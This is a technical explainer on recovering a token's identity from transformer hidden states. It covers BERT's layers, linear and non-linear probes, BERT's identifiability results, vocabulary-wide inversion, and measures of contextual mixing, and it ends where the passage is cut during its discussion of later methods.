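# Recovering a token's identity from transformer hidden states after contextual mixing

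## How a token's vector is built, and three senses of "recoverable"

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises that vector through a stack of layers that add information from the other tokens. A position's vector after a given layer is its *hidden state* at that layer. Recovering a token's identity means working out from hidden states which vocabulary entry was at a given position in the input.

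Researchers often assume that a token's hidden state still represents that token. When they diagram which word "attends to" which in the middle of a network, for example, they treat the vector at the position of "dog" as still standing for "dog". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, listed more than a dozen works that relied on this assumption without justifying it, and tested it. The question also matters for privacy. If the text can be recovered from hidden states, a company that stores them is storing what its users typed, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that data-protection duties should then apply.

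### From text to input embeddings

Much of the early evidence concerns BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in the paper *BERT*. Its smaller version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. One of the paper's example sentences, "my dog is hairy", is short enough to follow through the whole model.

The tokeniser first splits the sentence into entries from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Each of the four words here is one token, but a rarer word would be split into two or more. BERT also adds a special marker at each end, so the sentence fills six positions.

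The model then looks up the token in a table that stores one row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry, so every "dog" in every text gets the same row. BERT adds a row for the token's position in the sequence and another that marks whether it belongs to the first or second sentence in the input. The sum is the *input embedding*. At this point, no other word has influenced the vector for "dog".

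Newer models are larger but begin in much the same way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers. They use rotary position embedding to add word order during the attention step, described below, so the vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token.

### What one layer does to one position

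*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer layer, which has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Positions exchange information only in the attention block.

For the position of "dog", call it $i$, the attention block computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ in the sentence, including $i$ itself. It multiplies the vector at $i$ by one learned matrix to get a "query" and the vector at $j$ by another to get a "key". It then takes the dot product of the two, scales it, and passes the scores for all $j$ through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one. The block then transforms each vector $x_j$ by further learned matrices, a step written here as $f(x_j)$, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. BERT's smaller version does this twelve times in parallel, in twelve "heads" with separate matrices.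 In the notation of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, the output for position $i$, summed over heads $h$, is

$$a_i=\sum_{h}\sum_{j}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\,f^{(h)}(x_j).$$

The layer does not put $a_i$ in the place of the old vector. It adds $a_i$ to it, in what engineers call a residual connection. Layer normalisation follows: it subtracts from the vector $y$ the mean $m(y)$ of its own entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(y)$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

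$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\frac{y-m(y)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Last comes the feed-forward block $F$, two matrix multiplications with a non-linear function between them. It handles each position separately, so it can rework what the vector for "dog" already contains but cannot fetch anything from "hairy". The whole update of one position in one BERT layer is then

$$u_i=\mathrm{LN}(x_i+a_i),\qquad x_i^{\text{new}}=\mathrm{LN}\big(u_i+F(u_i)\big).$$

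Suppose a head at "dog" puts weight 0.2 on "dog" itself, 0.3 on "my", 0.1 on "is" and 0.4 on "hairy" (the numbers are invented). Four fifths of the attention weight goes to other words. But the residual connection also adds the whole old vector for "dog" to the sum $x_i+a_i$, so attention weights alone overstate the influence of context. That influence grows with depth, however. In the second layer, "dog" draws on a vector for "hairy" that already contains some of "my" and "is", and after twelve rounds of this *contextual mixing* every vector holds a blend of the entire sentence.

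Interpretability researchers like to picture the sequence of additions at one position as a *residual stream*, a running vector to which each block adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out for a model with the normalisation steps left out of the notation. After $\ell$ layers the hidden state is

$$h_\ell=h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k+\mathrm{MLP}_k\big),$$

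where $h_0$ is the input embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The input embedding is thus still a term of the sum at the last layer. It is tempting to conclude that the token must therefore be easy to find there, but the formula does not support that. The later terms can be much larger than $h_0$, and they can point against it and cancel it.

BERT normalises after each addition, as the original transformer did, so it rescales the old content together with the new. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-2 and the large models since then normalise only the copy that goes into each block, not the stream itself. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that vectors in BERT's stream therefore stay within a bounded size, while in the newer design they can grow without limit. It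 also notes that a linear map used to read a hidden state can absorb the centring and the gain, but not the division by $s(y)$, because $s(y)$ differs from vector to vector. The division changes a vector's length but not its direction, which is one reason to compare hidden states by angle.

### What masked and causal models must output

After the last layer, a language model converts the hidden state at a position into a probability for every vocabulary entry. The correct entry depends on the kind of model.

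BERT is a *masked* language model. During training, Devlin and colleagues' procedure picks 15% of the positions at random. It replaces the token with a mask symbol in 80% of these, replaces it with a random token in 10%, and leaves it unchanged in the other 10%. In all three cases, the model has to output the original token, using context from both sides. For example, if the procedure picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the input may become "my dog is [MASK]" or "my dog is table", or stay the same. An unchanged token looks exactly like one that was never picked, so, as Kobayashi and colleagues observe, a masked model given ordinary text in effect reproduces its input.

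GPT, Llama and gpt-oss are *causal* language models. Their attention blocks set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight. The state at "dog" therefore depends only on "my dog", and the state at "my" only on "my". The correct output at each position is the next token, so at "dog" a causal model should output "is", whereas a masked model should output "dog".

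### The puzzle in BERT's last layer

Brunner and colleagues measured both mixing and recovery in BERT. By their gradient-based measure, the median *own-token share* in the last layer, the fraction of a hidden state attributable to the input token at the same position, is 10.7%. For about 30% of tokens, another token in the sentence contributes more to the vector than the token itself does. Yet a single linear map, followed by a search for the closest input embedding in the same sentence, identifies the right token 93% of the time. The last two figures imply that at least 23% of tokens are identified correctly even though another token contributes more to their vectors.

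### Three questions behind one word

Part of the difficulty is that "recoverable" covers three questions, which can have different answers for the same model and layer.

**Distinctness.** Distinctness means that different inputs always leave different hidden states. Mathematicians call a map with this property *injective*. Transformers are not injective on arbitrary vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, sends a vector and its double to practically the same output. But a language model only receives sequences of tokens, and there are finitely many of a given length (about $8\times10^{17}$ sequences of four tokens with BERT's vocabulary). These land on isolated points in a continuous space, so they can still leave different hidden states. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes invertibility in the strict sense, which transformers lack, from invertibility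 on the inputs that occur. For causal models, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts leave different states at the last position, with probability one under standard random initialisation and training.

**Linear decodability** means that one fixed linear map can identify the token from its hidden state. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a small model trained on hidden states whose tokens are known and then tried on new ones. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix, perhaps adds a constant vector, and picks the highest-scoring token. It has no access to the rest of the text and cannot run the language model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ exist for which the average error of $Wh+b$ stays below a stated tolerance. Such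 a claim is meaningful only for a named model, layer, feature and set of texts. The 93% figure for BERT is a claim of this kind, with an error of 7%. Probes are deliberately restricted to linear maps because a more powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself and so reveal little about how the hidden state is organised.

**Recovery by search** means that someone who has the model can find the token by trying candidates. In a causal model, they run the model on each possible first token until the computed state matches the observed one, keep that token, and move on to the next position. This takes at most one run per vocabulary entry for every position. The search requires the model's weights and the hidden states at all positions, but the token doesn't have to be laid out in the vector in any convenient way. In a masked model, every state also depends on later tokens, so the text can't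 be searched one position at a time like this.

A toy model shows how distinctness and linear decodability come apart. Let the inputs have two words, "my" or "the" followed by "cat" or "dog", and let the hidden state at the second word have just two numbers:

| Input | Hidden state at the second word |
|---|---|
| my cat | (1, 1) |
| the cat | (−1, −1) |
| my dog | (1, −1) |
| the dog | (−1, 1) |

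All four states differ, so distinctness holds. Suppose some linear score $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". The two "cat" states are exact opposites, so their scores add up to $2b$, which must be positive. The two "dog" states are also exact opposites, so $2b$ must be negative too. This is a contradiction, so no such score exists, and the best linear probe gets three of the four states right.

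The token is still easy to recover, though. The product of the two numbers is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Search also works, since someone who has already recovered "my" can run the model on "my cat" and "my dog" and see which state matches. The linear probe fails because the first word flips the code for the second, and a fixed linear map cannot adjust for that.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out that an intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because classical information theory sets no limit on the reader's computing power. The paper instead measures usable information, which is only what a specified family of functions can extract. For a linear probe, that family is very restricted. Encrypting a text lowers its usable information, although its classical information stays the same, as *Understanding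 Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains.

Search cannot succeed without distinctness, since two candidates that produced the same state would be impossible to tell apart. Distinctness does not guarantee that a probe will work, because states can be distinct regardless of how far apart they lie or how they are arranged. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that information has been lost. Lee and colleagues caution that a linear probe may fail only because the information needs a non-linear reader. Nikolaou and colleagues go further for causal models, arguing from their theorem that missing information cannot explain a failure. Linear decodability can also change from layer to layer while distinctness holds throughout. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the token in these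 models is highest in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, and partly recovers after that.

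## Reading the input token from each layer of BERT

Brunner and colleagues posted their recovery experiments in 2019 and published a revised version in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The two versions report different results for BERT's last layer. In the first, even a non-linear probe failed to match almost a fifth of the hidden states there to their input tokens, and the team concluded that researchers could not take token identity for granted in late layers. The 93% for a linear map comes from the revised version, which used the same model and texts but measured the distance between vectors differently.

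### Regression, then a lookup

Write $x_i$ for the input embedding at position $i$, and $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at that position after layer $\ell$. Brunner and colleagues call a token *identifiable* at layer $\ell$ if some function $g$ turns its hidden state back into its input embedding, so that $g(h_i^{\ell})=x_i$. They could not prove that such a function exists, so they trained an approximate one, $\hat g_\ell$, for each layer. Its output is a list of 768 numbers that will almost never equal a real input embedding exactly. They therefore compared the output with the input embeddings of all the tokens in the same text and picked the nearest:

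$$\hat x_i=\hat g_\ell(h_i^{\ell}),\qquad \hat\imath=\arg\min_{j}\,d(\hat x_i,x_j).$$

The token counts as identified if $\hat\imath=i$, and the *identifiability rate* is the percentage of tokens identified. In "my dog is hairy", the map would estimate the input embedding of "dog" from the state at that position. The lookup would then be among six candidates, the four words and the two markers.

They measured the distance $d$ in two ways. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two points, and cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. They also tried two kinds of map. The linear one is a single matrix with no constant term, with about 590,000 learned numbers for the smaller version of BERT. The other is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, here with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a non-linear function. As a baseline, they skipped the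 map and searched for the input embedding nearest to the raw hidden state.

The texts came from the evaluation set of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), in which each example is a pair of sentences that BERT reads as one input. The set has 408 examples of 26 to 92 tokens, 21,723 tokens in all. Brunner and colleagues used 70% of the examples for training, 15% to decide when to stop training and 15% for testing, and repeated the experiment over ten different splits. They never divided one example between training and testing, so the map had not seen any test context before. Each map learned from roughly 15,000 tokens. A random pick would be right 1.7% of the time, by their average length of 58 tokens. (Dividing 21,723 by 408 gives 53, and a chance rate of 1.9%.)

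### What survives from layer 1 to layer 12

Up to layer 4, BERT's hidden states stay so close to their input embeddings that the lookup works without a trained map. After that, the baseline's identifiability rate falls almost linearly. Most of this fall occurs because later layers encode the token's identity differently, not because they lose it, since a trained linear map with cosine distance still identifies 93% of tokens at layer 12. An MLP trained with cosine distance does almost exactly as well.

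With L2 distance, the only measure in the 2019 version, the linear map reached 73% at layer 12 and the MLP reached 82%. Brunner and colleagues took that gap as evidence that the non-linear feed-forward blocks help preserve token identity. The gap nearly disappears under cosine distance, and they dropped the argument from the revised version.

They also tested each map on layers it had not been trained on. The linear map trained on layer 1 falls below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 starts at 94% on its own layer (the paper says 93% in one passage and 94% in another) and improves almost steadily the closer the layer is to the input. The map trained on layer 6 works well on earlier layers and poorly on later ones. A plausible reason is that a map trained on layer 12 can rely only on directions in the vector that are still usable after twelve rounds of contextual mixing,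 and these were usable in earlier layers too, whereas a map trained on layer 1 can also rely on directions that later layers overwrite.

Brunner and colleagues also tried to match each hidden state with the state at the same position one layer earlier. Even the untrained lookup does well at this, so a single layer changes a vector only slightly. The changes are larger towards the end of the network, and layer 12 behaves unlike the others. They suspected that the cause was BERT's second pre-training task, in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows another in the original text. This prediction uses only the state at the opening marker, so the task doesn't require the last layer to preserve the information in the other states.

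One way to check this is to fine-tune BERT, which means training it further on a particular task. Classification tasks also use only the state at the opening marker. When Brunner and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two such tasks, the untrained L2 lookup across the last layer became much less accurate, while the cosine lookup changed far less.

Using a different method, described below, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) also found in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* that fine-tuning affected recovery in only the last few layers. A statement about BERT's last layer therefore needs to specify whether the model is original or fine-tuned.

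Hidden states also contain some information about nearby tokens. Brunner and colleagues trained maps to recover the input token one, two or three positions to the left or right. These maps did much worse than those trained to recover the token at the state's own position, and they did worse still at greater distances and in deeper layers. Left and right neighbours gave different results, although BERT reads in both directions.

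### Whether identity lies in the angle

Cosine distance worked better than L2, so Brunner and colleagues conjectured that BERT encodes most of the identity information in the angle of a hidden state. In one sense this is almost bound to be true, because the length of a 768-dimensional vector is a single number and everything else about it is direction, and because layer normalisation rescales every vector.

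What needs explaining is why taking length into account should cost twenty percentage points. Part of the answer may lie in the regression. Expanding the squared L2 distance shows that the lookup picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$\hat x_i\cdot x_j-\tfrac12\lVert x_j\rVert^2 .$$

When several targets are plausible, a map trained to minimise L2 error does best by outputting a vector between them, which is short if they point in different directions. The L2 distance from a short output to each candidate depends mostly on the candidate's own length, so the lookup tends to pick the candidate with the shortest embedding, whatever its direction. Cosine distance avoids this because it ignores both lengths. The jump from 73% to 93% may therefore reflect a weakness of L2 regression as much as a property of BERT.

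The untrained lookups are better evidence for the conjecture because they involve no regression. From one layer to the next, the angle of a hidden state changes less than its length, and fine-tuning disturbs L2 lookups much more than cosine lookups. Both results fit the idea that length mostly interferes with reading the token.

However, raw angles can also be misleading. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) finds that a few entries of BERT's hidden states are consistently far larger than the rest. The paper traces them to the position embeddings and layer normalisation, and finds that they are a major cause of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions. If these large entries are common to all hidden states, they pull every cosine towards the same value and obscure the differences between tokens. A trained linear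 map can scale them down but an untrained cosine lookup cannot, which would help explain why the two give such different results at layer 12. The safer, weaker form of the conjecture is therefore that identity is readable from the angle *after* a learned linear map has removed what the vectors have in common.

### A few dozen candidates instead of the whole vocabulary

The 93% is clearly easier to reach because the lookup chooses only among the tokens of one sentence. A random guess would be right about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.003% if the lookup searched BERT's full vocabulary of 30,522 entries. The kind of alternatives matters even more than their number. The words of one sentence are mostly unrelated, so even a rough estimate of the embedding of "dog" will be nearer to "dog" than to "is". With the full vocabulary, the estimate would also have to be nearer to "dog" than to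 "dogs", "puppy" and "cat".

Looking up a hidden state's nearest entries in the full vocabulary, with no training, gives an idea of which tokens rank close to the input token. *Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (2022) gives an example from the original BERT, using the hidden state at "prepare". After layer 1 the nearest entry is "prepare" itself, followed by "prepares" and "preparing". After layer 6 the opening marker ranks above "prepare". By layer 12 "prepare" is tenth, behind three special markers and words such as "preparation", "readiness" and "assemble", though the word's topic is still easy to see.

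Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, followed the word "ashamed" in a film review through a BERT model fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative. "Ashamed" stays the nearest entry through layer 9, drops to second place at layer 10 and is not among the top five after that. At layer 12 the nearest entry for most positions in the review is "scenery", which does not occur in the review. When so many positions share one nearest neighbour, their vectors probably have a large component in common, as the work on oversized entries would predict. Each of these studies shows the layers for only one word, and fine-tuning also affected the second model's last layer. The studies illustrate how an untrained full-vocabulary lookup fails, but they don't measure how often it does.

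Trained probes do far better. Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021), in *InvBERT*, wanted to know whether libraries could publish BERT's vectors for copyrighted books in place of the text. They trained an MLP to identify which of the 30,522 vocabulary entries each output vector came from. They used fan fiction and older books from Project Gutenberg, and repeated the training with smaller and smaller parts of the data. The table gives a strict measure, the share of unseen sentences from the same source in which the MLP identified every token correctly.

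| Training data used | Fan fiction (action stories) | Project Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| All (5.9 million and 2.7 million lines) | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 91.1% |
| 1% | 79.0% | 50.4% |
| 0.1% | 21.8% | 4.2% |

For comparison, a probe that gets each token right 93% of the time, with independent errors, would recover only 48% of ten-token sentences intact. With enough data, a full-vocabulary probe therefore beats the same-sentence lookup of Brunner and colleagues by a wide margin. Tokens are thus recoverable from BERT's output without a small candidate set, though a small set allows recovery from very little data. An ordinary classifier has to learn each of the 30,522 vocabulary entries separately, and 15,000 training tokens cannot include them all. Regression onto input embeddings can recover a word that never occurred in training, because BERT's embedding table already contains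 the target.

A larger training set might have raised the rate further, although Brunner and colleagues judged that it would not have helped much. When they trained the MLP with L2 distance at layer 11 on growing parts of the training set, the rate rose only from 81% to 82% over the last tenth of the data. But it was 74% with half the data, so doubling the data added eight points. The results of Kugler and colleagues also suggest that more data could have helped, though their probe and target were different.

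When trained on 1% of the fan fiction or less, their probe turned "inferiors" into "subordinates" in one quotation and "pudding" into "dinner" in another. The same-sentence lookup used by Brunner and colleagues would usually miss such errors, because near-synonyms seldom appear in the same sentence. If a sentence contained "pudding" but not "dinner", an estimate halfway between the two would count as a success.

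Kao and colleagues trained no probe, so their results can't be due to something a probe learned. They applied BERT's output layer to the states of all the other layers, which it had never received during training. On unmasked sentences from film reviews, it recovered the right token more than 80% of the time at the intermediate layers of most of the models they tried. The exceptions were BERT's larger version, which scored lower, and the input embeddings. In one example, the output layer reproduced "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" exactly from layers 8 and 9, but from layer 12 it produced "sadseet" for "bittersweet" and a full stop for the opening "it".

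Kao and colleagues also tested ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, so they could make it deeper by applying that layer more times. At 50 layers, ALBERT-large still gave the right token about 80% of the time, so more rounds of mixing do not by themselves erase the token. They also point out that the residual connection does not guarantee that the token survives, since both versions of BERT have that connection and their scores are far apart.

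Neither result shows that a *linear* map would be enough to identify the token from the whole vocabulary, because BERT's output layer has a hidden layer of its own and Kugler and colleagues used an MLP. The 93% figure doesn't show this either, because it covers only a few dozen candidates.

### The position in the target

Brunner and colleagues used the whole input embedding as the target, including its position and sentence rows. In principle, a map could therefore find the right candidate without any information about the token's identity. If the hidden state at position 17 still encodes its position, the map can output the position row for 17, and the lookup will favour the candidate that contains the same row.

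This help is greatest in the early layers, where the token is easy to read anyway. Brunner and colleagues cite *Open Sesame* (2019), by Lin, Tan and Frank, as finding that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Because tokens remain largely identifiable long after that, Brunner and colleagues infer that BERT does not track identity by position alone. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) reports that the tokens that end a sentence, such as full stops and the separator marker, carry most of the remaining positional information through the layers.

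Newer models with the same design show a similar loss. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained six-layer masked language models on 22 billion tokens. The model that adds learned position embeddings to its input, as BERT does, lost most of its information about document structure in the final layer. They attribute the loss to the masked-word objective, which rewards the last layer for predicting tokens but not for encoding their positions. Their result concerns how a text divides into sentences and paragraphs, so it is only indirect evidence about exact positions.

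Neighbouring tokens are much harder to recover than the token itself, so the hidden state must contain some information about its own token beyond its position. If position were enough to pick the right candidate, a map that can turn "position 17" into the row for 17 should be about as able to turn it into the row for 18, and the token to the right would be as easy to find as the token itself. The full-vocabulary results are more direct evidence, because Kugler and colleagues and Kao and colleagues asked only for the vocabulary entry and gave no credit for position.

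In late layers, including position in the target may even lower the score. The map then has to reproduce the position part of the sum, which has largely faded from the hidden state, and any error in that part moves the estimate away from the right candidate. The effect is probably small when every candidate is a different word, but it can be serious when a word occurs twice.

### Words that occur twice

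MRPC consists of sentence pairs collected to study paraphrase, and paraphrases repeat words. Brunner and colleagues print one randomly chosen pair in tokenised form. The first sentence reports someone's remark that the "foodservice pie business" does not fit the company's long-term growth strategy, and the second quotes nearly the same words directly. In this pair, 31 of the 42 printed tokens occur more than once.

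Repetition makes the task harder, even though it leaves fewer different words to tell apart. By the definition above, the nearest candidate must be the input embedding at the *same position*, and the two copies of "strategy" have different embeddings because their position and sentence rows differ. A map that recovered every token but had no information about position would have to guess between copies of a repeated word. In this pair it would get 26 of 42 right on average, or 62%. In some of the 7% of errors at layer 12, the lookup may have found the right word in the wrong sentence.

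An average of 93% on texts like this also implies that the last layer still distinguishes many of the copies. It could do so without exact positions. In the printed pair, knowing which sentence a token belongs to would be enough to distinguish all the copies except the two of "the" in the first sentence. BERT receives this information in its input, as the sentence row. Context provides further clues, since the words around two copies are seldom all the same.

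Identifiability rates changed with depth in much the same way on two other datasets as on MRPC, which shows that the overall pattern depends little on paraphrase. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains short sentences, 11 tokens long on average, that leave little room for repeated words but make guessing easier, with a chance rate of 9%. MNLI pairs a sentence with another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Brunner and colleagues used its first 500 examples, with 19,839 tokens and a chance rate of 2.6%.

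## How much of a hidden state comes from other tokens

A trained map can find the right token for 93% of BERT's last-layer states, but that accuracy does not measure how much of each state comes from the token. Attention adds several vectors together, and inspecting the sum does not reveal how much each one contributed. Researchers therefore have to define what counts as a contribution, and their definitions give very different figures for BERT. By one measure, about 90% of a typical last-layer state comes from other tokens, while by another, only about 19% of each attention block's output comes from other positions.

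### Hidden Token Attribution

The first of these figures comes from Brunner and colleagues, who call their method Hidden Token Attribution. It measures how far a hidden state would move if the input embedding of one token changed by a tiny amount. The answer is a gradient, here a table of 768 × 768 partial derivatives, one for each pair of an input number and a hidden-state number. They take the size (norm) of this table for every token in the text and divide each by the total. The contribution of token $j$ to the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is then

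$$c^{\ell}_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{\big\lVert \partial h_i^{\ell}/\partial x_j\big\rVert}{\sum_{k}\big\lVert \partial h_i^{\ell}/\partial x_k\big\rVert}.$$

The contributions to one state add up to 1, and the own-token share is $c^{\ell}_{i\leftarrow i}$. If the gradient for "dog" had size 3 and the sizes of the gradients for the other five positions added up to 7, the own-token share would be 30%.

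On the same sentence pairs as in the recovery experiments, the median own-token share is 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, every token is the largest single contributor to its own state. This is no longer true for 18% of tokens at layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers. If a state drew equally on all 58 tokens of an average text, each would have a share of 1.7%, so the median token still has about six times an equal share at the end of the network. The shares also depend on text length and are slightly larger on the short sentences of CoLA, where fewer tokens contribute to each state.

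From layer 4 onwards, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share of their own input in their hidden states than determiners, prepositions, pronouns and symbols do. The nearest neighbours contribute the most context at every depth, although tokens more than ten positions away contribute a growing share in the later layers. Brunner and colleagues point out that BERT must have learned to favour nearby tokens, since attention can reach any position equally easily. In their example about the pie business, "strategy" takes much of its context from "growth", the word before it. The opening marker, [CLS], instead takes most of its context from tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, which would help BERT predict whether the second sentence follows the first.

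Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, checked the method inside single attention heads, where the attention weights show exactly how the head combines its inputs. Over 1,800 examples, the gradient-based contributions and the attention weights had a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of the heads. This test is weaker than it looks because a head's output is a weighted sum, so its gradient with respect to one input vector is roughly the attention weight times a matrix that is the same for all inputs. That almost guarantees a high correlation. The check also does not cover the residual connections, normalisation or feed-forward blocks.

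Pascual and colleagues also traced the output of each head back to the input tokens, and found that the tokens' contributions no longer matched the attention pattern. Heads in BERT's later layers attend mostly to positions further right in the text, but the input tokens that contribute to their output lie about evenly on both sides, because the vectors the heads attend to already contain information from the left.

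### Attention weights and attention rollout

Attention weights take much less computation to obtain than gradients, since the model computes them anyway. Taken alone, they suggest almost total mixing. Kobayashi and colleagues, whose 2021 paper supplied the notation for the attention block, found that BERT gives on average 97.1% of its attention weight to other positions.

Attention weights are a flawed measure of mixing because they don't account for the residual connection and are not unique in long texts. Brunner and colleagues proved that, because each head in BERT works with vectors of 64 numbers, infinitely many other sets of weights would generally produce exactly the same output for a text longer than 65 tokens.

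Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct the first fault with a method called attention rollout. They average the attention weights of a layer over its heads, which gives a matrix $A$ with one row for each position. They then mix $A$ in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection because it passes each vector to its own position unchanged. Multiplying the results for all layers gives the contribution of every input token to every state:

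$$\hat A^{\ell}=0.5\,A^{\ell}+0.5\,I,\qquad R^{\ell}=\hat A^{\ell}\hat A^{\ell-1}\cdots\hat A^{1}.$$

In the invented example from the first section, the attention weight from "dog" to itself is 0.2, so its own-token share after one layer is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5, or 60%. If the second layer has the same weights, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% stays at the "dog" position through both layers. A little more returns through other words. The weight from "dog" to "hairy" is 0.4, which rollout halves to 0.2. If 10% of "hairy" came from "dog" in the first layer, this path adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points, to the share. The matrix product adds up all such paths.

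Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" symbol and recording how the prediction changed. In the last layer, this importance had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a small pre-trained relative of BERT, where they measured importance with gradients instead, rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13.

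The equal split is rollout's weak point, because a block adds its input and its attention output one to one, and the two vectors can differ in length. If the input is five times as long as the attention output, the sum consists mostly of the input. Researchers still use rollout, but with narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as describing only what attention passes between positions, and notes that the other components transform the vectors further. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) replaces the fixed half with an adjustable proportion $\alpha$, making each layer's matrix $(1-\alpha)I+\alpha A$.

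### Measuring the vectors that a block adds

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths instead of assuming them. Once BERT has processed a text, the attention weights and the divisor $s(y)$ in the layer normalisation are known numbers. The output of an attention block then splits exactly into one vector for each input position, plus a constant. They add up the vectors from all other positions to get the context's part. The position's own part consists of the old vector, which arrives through the residual connection, and whatever the position contributes to itself through attention. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

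$$r_i=\frac{\lVert \text{context's part}\rVert}{\lVert \text{context's part}\rVert+\lVert \text{own part}\rVert}.$$

They computed this ratio for the smaller version of BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, 122 tokens long on average. They compared it with four simpler versions of the ratio that leave out some of the steps.

| What the measure counts | Mean mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
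| Lengths of the vectors that attention adds up | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection fixed at half | 48.6% |
| Lengths of the vectors, including the residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same lengths after layer normalisation | 18.8% |

The last figure is an average over tokens and layers, and individual values range from 1.3% to 61.3%. The average varies little across models and texts. Twenty-five copies of BERT, trained from different random starting points, average 17.5%, and RoBERTa, a similar masked model, averages 16.2%. On three other datasets, the original BERT averages between 18.3% and 18.6%, although their texts are much shorter.

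Including the residual connection lowers the ratio from 85.2% to 22.3%, so the output of attention must be much shorter than the vector it is added to. Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons. The matrices in BERT's attention blocks shrink a typical vector to about 88% of its length. Attention also tends to put large weights on frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are short, so much of the weight has little effect. Layer normalisation then lowers the ratio from 22.3% to 18.8%, because its learned gain scales down the context's part more than the token's own part.

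Frequent words have higher mixing ratios than rare ones in BERT, except in its smallest versions. This fits the finding from Hidden Token Attribution that a smaller share of a function word's hidden state comes from the word itself. In the middle and later layers, mask symbols take in more context than ordinary tokens, with mixing ratios of 19% to 30% compared with 15% to 20% overall.

### Why the two measures disagree after one layer

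Hidden Token Attribution gives a median own-token share of 30.6% after layer 1. Matching that share would require a mixing ratio of about 69% in the first attention block, which is higher than Kobayashi and colleagues found for any single token in any layer. The feed-forward block, which only Hidden Token Attribution covers, may explain part of the gap. The two methods also measure token contributions differently.

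Hidden Token Attribution adds up the sizes of the other tokens' contributions, whereas the mixing ratio adds the vectors first and then measures the length of the sum. When vectors point in different directions, their sum can be much shorter than their combined lengths. Suppose 57 neighbours each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles. The lengths add up to 57, but the sum of the vectors has a length of only $\sqrt{57}$, about 7.5. If the token's own contribution also has a length of 7.5, the mixing ratio is 50%, but counting the neighbours separately gives the token only 7.5 out of 64.5, or 12%. Both figures are correct, because the mixing ratio compares the token with the context as a whole, while Hidden Token Attribution compares it with each neighbour in turn.

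The methods also treat short vectors differently. Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient shows how strongly the output would respond to a change in an input vector but does not account for the vector's size. A full stop with a large attention weight and a tiny transformed vector adds almost nothing to the sum, yet its gradient can be large.

### Later methods

The mixing ratio covers one attention block and excludes the feed-forward block that follows. Several groups extended it to a whole layer or the whole model.

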